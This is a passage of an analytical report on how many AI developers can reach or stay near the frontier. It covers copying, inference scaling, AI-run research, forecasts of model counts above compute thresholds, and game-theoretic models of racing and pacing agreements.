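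Developers of open models may stop publishing weights, and their policies have changed often. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow eventually. Alibaba has moved towards closed releases, while Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek-R1's success. If developers stopped publishing weights, newcomers could still start from those already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the frontier each month. Newcomers that avoid Chinese models already have a similar disadvantage, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is nearly three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

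### Which followers to count

A follower that depends on copying can reach a level of capability only after another developer has, while a developer that makes its own discoveries could advance the frontier even if every rival stopped. Followers still belong in a count of organisations with near-frontier models, because what a model can do doesn't depend on how its developer built it, but they don't belong in a count of those that could advance the frontier alone.

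The second count is smaller but harder to make. A developer isn't dependent just because it publishes its weights or does some distillation. DeepSeek, for example, invented a memory-saving design and a reinforcement learning method that Epoch AI cites as notable innovations. A better test is how far a developer would fall behind if it could no longer copy. In the example above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would go from four months behind to 13. A count with a 180-day limit would exclude it, but it would still reach today's frontier in a little over a year. If the leaders made no progress in that time, it could then start to overtake them.

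## What a shift to inference compute does to the number of developers

A developer that has trained or copied a good model can get better results from it by letting it work longer on each task, though each use then costs more. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes two ways to use this extra inference compute. Developers can use it at deployment, when a customer gives the model a task, or during training, when the model's longer and better answers are used to train its successor. Using it at deployment might let more developers compete, while using it during training could put one or two of them far ahead.

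That report, published in October, is more cautious than Ord's February essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). In February, Ord expected spending at deployment to make open-weight and stolen models less valuable and to break rules based on training compute. By October, Ord thought it would make those models only somewhat less valuable and would complicate the rules. The October report adds two arguments. Somebody who wants help with only a few tasks, such as building a biological weapon, can afford to run a stolen model for a long time. Models from large training runs also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still come from developers with a lot of compute. Both times, Ord suggested only tentatively that the shift might give smaller developers more room to compete.

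### One model at two inference budgets

AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested the same models with larger and larger token budgets and recorded which tasks they could complete. One measure is the length of the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is how long the task would take a skilled person. The table uses AISI's rough figures for what were then the frontier models and assumes a price of $2 per million tokens.

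| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Cost of one task | $5 | $100 |
| Cost of 10 million tasks | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Tasks per day on chips that process 2.5 trillion tokens a day | 1 million | 50,000 |

The price is invented, but the ratio between the columns doesn't depend on it. With twenty times the tokens, the model can handle tasks seven times as long, with no extra spending on training by the developer. A research team would pay $1,000 for ten hard tasks, while a company would pay $1 billion for ten million, which is five times the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at GPT-4's price per operation. Customers may well accept the higher price, since a person paid $100 an hour would charge $1,400 for a 14-hour task.

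AISI found that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on software engineering tests rose by about 25%. About 8% of its cyber tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

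In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to measure how much of the progress from reasoning models came from longer answers. Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet model, assumed to be its starting point. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the earlier model's score fell below that line. That distance is the gain from reinforcement learning (RL) when both models write equally long answers. Ord attributes the rest of the improvement to the inference compute used for longer answers.

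| Test | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens, so each cost about 30 times as much. Ho and Berg had attributed only about half the gain to longer answers, using the same data. Ord replies that their split missed some of the increase in length, because the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one even with reasoning switched off.

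This is good evidence, but it covers only one pair of models from one company and is nearly two years old. OpenAI's pretraining has sped up since then, so longer answers probably explain less of the progress made in 2026. The older model could not have matched Sonnet 3.7 just by writing more, because Sonnet 3.7 had learned through RL to make use of long reasoning. A follower has to learn how to do that training before it can improve its models by spending more on inference.

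### Who could build a competitive model

Ord thinks there may be room for smaller developers if the next hundredfold increase in compute goes into deployment. More of a developer's cost would then depend on use, so having many customers to share the up-front cost would be less of an advantage.

In Sutton's first model, higher running costs alone would not bring in more firms, because the number of firms depends only on market size and the cost of entry. If the running cost rises tenfold for every firm, the price rises tenfold, customers buy a tenth as much, and each firm earns what it did before. More firms can enter only if training a competitive model gets cheaper or customers spend more in total.

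Training could get cheaper if inference can replace some of it. In February, Ord gave a rule of thumb for this, counted in powers of ten:

effective training compute = training compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

As a rule of thumb, ten times the inference compute is worth about five times the training compute, though the research that Ord draws on gives a range of 3 to 10 times. Under the rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need 27 times as many tokens per task to match the leader. It would need 125 times as many at the low end of the range and 10 times as many at the high end.

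The follower's tokens would be cheaper, though, because on the Chinchilla recipe a tenth of the training compute produces a model about a third as large, which costs about a third as much per token to run. The follower's cost per task would then be about 8.5 times the leader's. If the leader spent $200 million on training and pays $5 per task, the follower spent $20 million and pays $42. The follower's total bill is lower for the first 4.8 million tasks and higher after that. A bank that trains a model for its own staff might never reach that number, but a company handling a million tasks a day would reach it in five days.

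Ord notes that leading developers usually spend more compute on deployment than on training. When deployment dominates, using ten times as many tokens per task raises the total bill almost tenfold, while using ten times as much training compute raises it only about threefold, mainly through the cost of running a larger model. Developers with many customers therefore have good reason to keep enlarging their training runs, even if smaller developers prefer to rely on inference.

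AISI's results also show that a follower can use extra inference to match the leader's ordinary product, but has much more trouble matching the leader's best work. One recent model could handle tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million, which beat the leader's result with 2.5 million. If its performance rises smoothly between the two budgets, about six times the leader's tokens would have been enough to match that result. But the leader reaches 14 hours with 50 million tokens, and the other model would need around 400 million to match that, provided that its performance doesn't level off first. AISI also found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

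### Who could run it at scale

Far more organisations can afford to run a model on a few expensive tasks than can afford to train it. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Thousands of companies and criminal groups could pay that, but a million tasks at the same price would cost $1 billion.

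Running a model at scale takes chips, and most of them are in the United States. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone there since 2022, and about 10% to China. Chinese developers build the best open-weight models, but American cloud companies have far more hardware to run them on. A cloud company that has never trained a frontier model can offer a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot to millions of customers, perhaps more easily than Moonshot can. Location matters less within a country, because a developer can run inference on rented capacity at several smaller sites, while a large training run needs one giant data centre.

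The capacity to run agents is growing faster than raw computing power. In one year, capacity grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Much of the difference comes from newer chips that are better suited to running agents, so developers with the latest hardware gain the most.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027, running the most capable models nonstop, could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could supply the hours of 8 billion employees, or 11 to 57 times as many. By Ord's rule of thumb, using all those hours to work longer on each task would help about as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 17. DeepSeek's model probably could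 not use that much extra time productively on most tasks, but even part of the gain would help a developer whose main weakness is a small training budget.

There may also be more capacity than customers want. Li and Bye calculate that this hardware would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if only a fifth of it served paying customers at current prices. But leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. A glut would lower the price of inference for developers that rent their chips. Prices for a given level of performance are already falling faster than they did for any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026). This makes last year's frontier models cheap to run, but the leading developers can still use the savings to run their models longer on each task.

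### Using inference to train the next model

When developers use inference compute during training, they run the long reasoning once instead of on every task. Ord's simplest example is synthetic data. A reasoning model writes many proofs and programs, the developer tests them automatically, and the best ones go into the next model's pretraining data. This could let pretraining keep growing when good human text runs short.

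A developer can also repeat the process with each new model, as DeepMind did in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind started with an untrained neural network. In each game, a search program ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, and found much better moves than the network chose alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those better moves and the results of the games. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better training data for the next round.

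After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had a rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the earlier version. Without any search, the final network reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. By then, most of what it had learned through compute-intensive search was available with almost no extra computation per move.

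A language model developer that managed this would again have high fixed costs and low running costs, which favours a few large firms. It could also sell a better model at the old price per task. Ord is unsure that it would work, because the gains might stop after a few rounds, each round might need a larger model, or the method might work only in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In October 2025, Ord added that nobody had yet seen a developer use it successfully on language models.

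Outsiders might not notice if a developer used inference compute to improve its models. The developer could keep the improved model internal and use it to train the next one, and the same chips can serve customers or generate training data.

### AI that does AI research

Developers also use inference to run agents that write code, carry out experiments and analyse the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized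 models.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

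*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If so, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. The drop could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, but METR says it could also mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

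Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes that its rivals don't already know everything it does. The redactions include the analysis of what might slow further progress, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Readers therefore can't check METR's statement that it found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

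*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's own agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents were much better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models.

OpenAI's use of agents is growing very quickly. In September its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If 500 researchers each used that much on 250 days a year, the annual bill would be $300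 million, more than a 10^26 FLOP training run costs. OpenAI can run its own models for less than the list price, but a follower that relies on a rival's models has to pay it, and can't use the models the rival keeps internal.

### When a lead in research grows

AI-run research has increasing returns if each step forward in AI speeds up research more than enough to offset the extra difficulty of the next step. Suppose the first step takes 12 months and every step makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each new step needs 1.2 times as much work as the last, the next three take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. A follower that stays six months behind is half a step behind at the start and almost a full step behind by the end. If each new step needs 1.8 times as much work, the next three take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months, and the same follower is less than a third of a step behind by the end.

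Revenue can add to a research lead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that a developer with more revenue can buy more compute, and that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. A developer that gives away its weights earns less revenue. Two companies could both stay ahead if each had highly capable agents and enough revenue to run them.

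Bottlenecks elsewhere in the research process would limit the leaders. Thomas Kwa considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of researchers' time, even instant coding can only double their pace. This may partly explain why Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, while its models improved only about twice as fast. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity.

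Experiments may be a harder limit, because they need chips. An agent can propose a hundred changes to a training method in an afternoon, but testing them on large models might occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Anthropic says research progress depends mostly on how many experiments a developer can run and how quickly it gets the results. If agents mostly wait for chips, research can't speed up much faster than the supply of computing power grows. The developers with the most chips would keep an advantage, but that advantage would not compound. Google would benefit, and Meta might too if it learned to use its chips better.

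Leaks of ideas would help developers with fewer chips. Suppose AI-run research doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, so that a sixfold yearly gain becomes a 36-fold one. The earlier formula for a follower's lag gives these results for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, if the leader's spending has levelled off:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | When the follower gets each improvement | Follower's lag | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
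| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6-fold | At once | 13 months | 10 times |
| 6-fold | Six months late | 18 months | 24 times |
| 36-fold | At once | 7 months | 10 times |
| 36-fold | Six months late | 13 months | 60 times |

Even with a six-month delay, faster research shortens the lag but raises the leader's advantage in effective compute from 24 times to 60. If nothing leaks and the follower's own algorithms improve only sixfold a year, the advantage grows sixfold every year and the follower never catches up.

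So far, followers seem to have shared in much of the speed-up. If a developer had been three months behind in October 2025 and kept improving at the old pace while the leader doubled its own, it would have been more than eight months behind by December 2026. Moonshot was only 93 days behind. The comparison is rough, because METR's estimate includes unreleased models and Moonshot's lag covers only public ones. Followers may be falling further behind the unreleased models, which they can't yet see or copy.

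### Conditions for more or fewer frontier developers

The shift to inference is most likely to add frontier developers if longer reasoning keeps making up for smaller training runs and the methods for teaching models to reason this way spread quickly. The newcomers would probably be developers with few customers, or specialists in fields such as programming where models can check their own work. They could serve a mass market only if inference chips became plentiful. Otherwise, the number of organisations that can build a near-frontier model could rise while the number that can run one for millions of people stays about the same.

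The number of frontier developers would fall if the leaders used their best models mainly for research and kept both the models and the resulting methods secret long enough to make another advance. They would also need enough chips to test the ideas their agents produce. Only one developer might then remain at the frontier, or two if they started close together.

In late 2026, neither outcome is certain. Followers are still months behind the best public models, but the leaders now have research agents that followers can't buy, and use them on a scale that few could afford. If the leaders start to progress twice as fast as followers, the lag will grow by about six months every year. A few months of data wouldn't show this, because a single release can move the lag by weeks.

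## Forecasts of how many models and developers will be near the frontier

Two detailed forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many AI models will exceed given levels of training compute. Neither estimates the number of developers, but dividing the model counts by an estimate of how many models each developer releases gives a rough figure.

### Dividing a budget of computing power

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, treat the world's AI computing power as a budget that developers divide among training runs:

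1. The total computing power used for AI grows 4.1-fold a year.
2. Developers spend 40% of it on training at first and 30% later.
3. The largest run takes a certain share of the training compute.
4. Runs of other sizes take the rest, which determines how many there are.

The falling share of compute used for training matters much less than the growth in total compute. Over three years, 4.1-fold annual growth multiplies total compute by 69. If the training share drops from 40% to 30% over the same period, training compute still grows 52-fold.

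Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models to exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 to exceed 10^26 FLOP (90% intervals). But they expect the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to stay at 14 to 16 a year.

They link the largest run's share of training compute to how concentrated the market is. A simplified version shows why this matters. Suppose developers spend as much compute in total on runs 10–20% as large as the largest run as they do on runs 80–90% as large, and likewise for every other band of equal width. If the largest run takes a share s of all training compute, the number of runs within a factor of ten of it is

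n = ln(10)/s

If the largest run takes a 15% share, the result is about 15 runs, which is close to the published forecast. A 30% share would give fewer than eight.

### Starting from the largest data centre

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from a median scenario in which the largest cluster of chips costs $200 billion in 2030. That would buy 5.6 million H100s at about $36,000 each, including servers and networking. In 100 days, they could do about 2.4×10^28 FLOP of useful work. Better chips raise this about 5.5-fold by 2030, and longer training runs nearly double it again, so the largest run would use about 2×10^29 FLOP.

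Next, Epoch AI estimates how much compute other models use relative to the largest one, based on the pattern from 2010 to 2024. It adjusts this pattern so that a chosen number of models have more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. It then draws a year's worth of models from the adjusted pattern and counts those above each threshold. It includes only "notable" models, such as those that are state of the art, highly cited or widely used.

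| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Largest run in 2030, calculated as above | 4×10^28 FLOP | 2×10^29 FLOP | 1×10^30 FLOP |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
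| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario extends past trends. In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction, but disappointing progress stops further growth and only one or two developers keep spending at the top level. The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone, while in most projections all AI data centres together use around 100 gigawatts in 2030. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely.

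### Where the two forecasts part

Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's forecast of about 30. Epoch AI's count then grows faster, to 80 at the start of 2028 and 235 at the start of 2030. That growth implies roughly 140 at the start of 2029, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range for that date.

Investment explains part of the difference. In Epoch AI's median scenario, spending on the largest cluster triples every year, and the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, training compute grows less than 4.1-fold a year when its share of total compute is falling.

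The assumptions about concentration have the opposite effect. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run uses about 20% of all training compute. About nine models would be within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2028, compared with 14 to 16 in Kumar and Manning's forecast. Epoch AI still forecasts more models above 10^26 FLOP because it assumes that the number of notable models grows 18% a year, whereas Kumar and Manning divide a fixed compute budget among models.

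Epoch AI's count of models above 10^26 FLOP depends less on concentration at the top as time passes. In 2025, a model had to be near the frontier to exceed that threshold. By 2030, when the largest training run could be 2,000 times the threshold, an average notable model would exceed it.

### Fixed lines and moving lines

An example with four developers shows why the two kinds of count behave so differently. Each developer trains one model a year and quadruples its compute every year. Behind the leader, each of the others uses a quarter as much compute as the developer ahead of it. The fixed threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

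| Year | Compute used by the four runs, in units of 10^26 FLOP | New models at or above the line | Total so far | Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 0.25, 0.06, 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 0.25, 0.06 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 16, 4, 1, 0.25 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 64, 16, 4, 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

No developer has caught up with another, but the number of models above the threshold has risen from one to ten. From year five, it grows by four a year, while the number of developers above the threshold stays at four.

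This has already happened at a lower level of compute. Epoch AI counted two models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and more than 40 released in 2023.

If every tenfold range of sizes contains the same number of runs, n, then the number of new models above a fixed line T in a year is

n · log₁₀(C_max / T)

where C_max is the compute of the largest run so far. With n = 15, this simple rule comes close to Kumar and Manning's results. The calculation below uses Epoch AI's estimates of 5×10^25 FLOP for the largest run in 2023 and 2024 and 4.6×10^26 in 2025, followed by 4.1-fold yearly growth.

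| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2026, simple rule | 80 | 29 |
| End of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median | 77 | 24 |
| End of 2028, simple rule | 176 | 95 |
| End of 2028, Kumar and Manning's 90% interval | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

The rule also implies that the count depends little on continued growth. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the largest run grew at that rate, the count above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028 would be 75 instead of 95. If the largest run stopped growing after 2025, the count would still reach 40. Halving n would reduce the count from 95 to 47, so a more concentrated market could lower it about as much as a stop in scaling.

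### From models to developers

The number of frontier models can exceed the number of frontier developers because one developer can release several models. Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries up to mid-2025. These models come from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. OpenAI has eight, Google has six, Anthropic has five, and the other nine developers have one or two each.

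There are fewer developers nearer the frontier. The largest run on the list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP. Six models with compute estimates, including Grok-3, are within a factor of ten of that figure, and they come from five developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Eight more models have no estimate and might also be within that range, but they all belong to OpenAI or Google. The range therefore includes between six and 14 models, all from the same five developers. These five also appear in the tool that Epoch AI introduced in September 2026 to track how much computing power top frontier developers use.

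Those figures give 1.2 to 2.8 models per developer near the frontier. Dividing Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models a year by this range gives 5 to 13 developers. Epoch AI's median of 11 models in 2030 gives 4 to 9, and the aggressive scenario's 56 gives 20 to 47. These ranges are rough because the models on the list came out over more than two years, and a developer might release fewer models in any single year.

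Established developers add models every year, so the total above a fixed compute threshold has to be divided by a larger number of models per developer. The list covers about 27 months from the release of GPT-4. Over the five years to 2030, three to eight models per developer seems a reasonable guess. Epoch AI's median of 235 models above 10^26 FLOP would then come from about 30 to 80 developers. That many developers is plausible because, if chips do 1.3 times as much work per dollar each year as the year before, a run that would have cost $200 million at GPT-4's prices would cost about $30 million in 2030.

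A compute gap can also be expressed as a delay. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, algorithms improve sixfold a year and everyone gets the improvements at once, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about nine months behind. Counting the models within a factor of ten of the leader's compute is then roughly the same as counting those within a year of the leader. To stay within 90 days, a developer needs nearly half the leader's compute. About a third of the models within a factor of ten would meet that limit, which suggests two to four developers.

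Capability doesn't follow compute exactly. Meta and xAI rank higher in a count by compute than in one by capability, and Moonshot ranks lower.

### How the forecasts compare with the evidence so far

Epoch AI tested its general approach on past data. Extrapolating from data up to 2022, it missed the 2024 counts by an average of five models across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. Those results are fairly good, but they are little evidence of how well the approach works when developers publish less and less about their training.

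By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The simple rule gives 33 and five. The match at 10^25 FLOP is partly luck, because another 22 models might belong on the list.

Developers would have had to release 44 more models above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more above 10^26 FLOP in about 18 months to reach Kumar and Manning's medians by the end of 2026. Releasing 44 more above 10^25 would require about twice the earlier rate, which is believable after a year and a half of heavy investment. Releasing 22 more above 10^26 looks too high, because Anthropic was one of the developers most likely to produce them and most of its 2026 models used less compute than that.

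Overestimating Anthropic's compute would not be enough to invalidate the forecast. Anthropic made five of the 33 models on the list, and the same share of 24 would be three or four. It would matter more if outsiders had also overestimated other developers' compute, which they may have. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of 2.2-fold, or treats the developer's supply of chips as evidence of a large run. Both methods can mislead when algorithms improve quickly. A more efficient model looks as if it used more compute than it did, and a company with a huge cluster may use most of it for experiments and serving customers.

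Anthropic told one author that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note reproduced in Willison (2025). Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3×10^26 FLOP, but now says in the discussion started by backslashN that several were probably below 10^26.

If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, they count too many models above a fixed compute threshold but the right number within a given factor of the largest run. With n = 15, a twofold overestimate adds four or five models a year above the threshold. An error about the largest run alone barely changes the number above the threshold but shifts the number close to that run. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10^25 FLOP, but Mertens and colleagues used an estimate about 60 times as high. If the higher estimate were right, only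 two developers, OpenAI and xAI, would have had a model within a factor of ten of the largest run, rather than five.

Some errors make the counts too low. Public lists leave out unreleased models, such as the three in Kaplan's charts. Epoch AI also points out that developers now use a lot of compute to produce synthetic data and train teacher models, and that existing rules often don't count this compute towards a model's total.

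### Rough ranges for each scenario

Neither forecast models a large shift to inference, although Kumar and Manning allow for a small one by assuming that training's share falls. The slowdown scenario needs two rows, one for a shortage of money or chips and one for shrinking returns. Epoch AI got its lowest count by combining weak investment with extreme concentration, which it says isn't necessarily a likely combination. Having only one or two developers at the top fits a shortage better than shrinking returns, because shrinking returns would help followers catch up.

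CNAS, an American think tank, forecast that if scaling continued, a few developers would dominate the frontier while less capable models proliferated rapidly. It expected the cost of matching a given capability to fall about 1,000-fold in five years.

In the table, "at the frontier" means no more than 90 days behind the best public model, and the fixed threshold is 10^26 FLOP. The scenario rows are for about 2030. "Published" marks a forecast of the number of developers, "converted" marks a published model count divided by models per developer, and "inferred" marks an estimate based on the mechanisms in earlier sections. The inferred ranges are guesses, and their direction is more reliable than their size.

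| Scenario | At the frontier | Within a year of it | Above the fixed threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2026, for comparison | 3 | At least 6, counting Z.ai | xAI and perhaps 4 others |
| Scaling continues | Level: 2 to 4 (inferred) | Level or slightly up: 4 to 13 (converted) | Up steeply: 30 to 80 (converted) |
| Scaling slows because returns shrink | Up: 3 to 8 (inferred) | Up: 8 to 15 (inferred) | Up: 8 to 20 (converted) |
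| Scaling slows because money or chips run short | Down: 1 or 2 (published) | Level or down: 2 to 6 (inferred) | Up slowly: 8 to 20 (converted) |
| Spending shifts to inference for customers | Up: 3 to 8 (inferred) | Up: 8 to 15 (inferred) | Up slowly: 8 to 20 (inferred) |
| Spending shifts to AI-run research that stays secret | Down: 1 or 2 (inferred) | Down: 1 to 5 (inferred) | Up slowly: 8 to 20 (inferred) |

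## How the number of developers affects agreements

Developers that agree to slow down face much the same incentives as firms that agree to keep prices high. Each member gains if everyone complies, but could gain more by cheating while the others comply. Such agreements are harder to sustain as the group grows, and a standard result from cartel economics gives a rough idea of how much harder.

### When cheating pays

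Suppose n equal firms share a gain of 1 in every period, so each receives 1/n. A firm that cheats takes the whole gain for one period and then gets nothing, because the others never cooperate again. Let δ be the weight a firm gives to a gain one period from now, compared with the same gain today. Complying is worth 1/n + δ/n + δ²/n and so on, which adds up to (1/n)/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 1. The agreement therefore holds if

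δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The minimum weight is 0.67 for three firms, 0.83 for six and 0.95 for twenty.

Real developers don't have equal shares of the gain. A firm with a share s needs a weight of at least 1 − s, so a follower with a 5% share needs 0.95 even in a group of three. The punishment is also milder than the model assumes, because AI companies that race still earn money. If racing gives each firm half of what it would earn by cooperating, the minimums rise to 0.80, 0.91 and 0.97. But safety isn't divided up like profit. If slowing down prevents a disaster, each of twenty companies benefits as much as each of three would, which makes an agreement among a large group easier to sustain than the formula implies.

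The model also assumes that nobody knows when the last period will be. If firms knew, they would all cheat in that period, and so would have no reason to comply in the one before it.

Slow detection makes an agreement among many firms much harder to sustain, because a firm gives less weight to being caught by the others if it will happen later. The table uses an assumed weight of 0.8 for gains one year away.

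| Time until the others detect cheating | Weight on gains at that time | Largest group that holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.95 | 18 firms |
| 6 months | 0.89 | 9 firms |
| 1 year | 0.80 | 5 firms |
| 2 years | 0.64 | 2 firms |

A large prize for cheating has a similar effect. If a firm that cheats gets V times the group's one-period gain, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/(nV). With three firms and V = 10, the minimum δ is 0.97. If the cheating firm wins everything permanently, no amount of patience is enough to sustain the agreement.

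Fear of a disaster could still deter firms from cheating. Suppose racing for a permanent win has a probability r of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, and complying avoids this risk. A firm that cheats expects 1 − r of the prize, while a firm that complies gets 1/n of it, where n is the number of firms. Complying is better only if r is more than 1 − 1/n, which is 67% for three firms and 95% for twenty. If firms consider a disaster as bad as winning is good, these figures halve.

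### The race if there is no agreement

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race with no agreement in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, teams consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

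What teams know affects how careful they are:

- If they know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e.
- If each knows only its own capability c, it chooses c/(1 + (n − 1)e).
- If they know no capabilities, not even their own, each chooses μ/(ne).

Each result has a maximum of 1. With μ = 4 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | They know no capabilities | Each knows its own | They know everyone's |
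| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 32% |
| 6 | 33% | 43% | 50% |
| 20 | 80% | 81% | 81% |

Extra teams raise the risk here because the leader usually has a rival close behind and can't be very cautious without risking its lead. Halving enmity reduces the risk for six fully informed teams from 50% to 31%. If skill matters less and cutting corners matters more (μ = 1, e = 1), the risk is at least two-thirds even with three teams.

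Developers can't monitor a pacing agreement without revealing something about their progress. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Such openness could help developers reach and keep an agreement, but the model suggests it could make the race more dangerous if they fail to agree.

### Voluntary commitments and waiting periods

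Six companies have made voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The group includes all three frontier developers but no Chinese companies. The absence of Chinese companies matters little so far, because a follower that stays out avoids some costs but doesn't gain much time. Since the commitments cause so little delay, the accord is weak evidence that six companies could keep a promise to delay their best models.

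Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, each of which needs more participants:

1. Developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has committed to this alone and wants governments to require it of other frontier companies.
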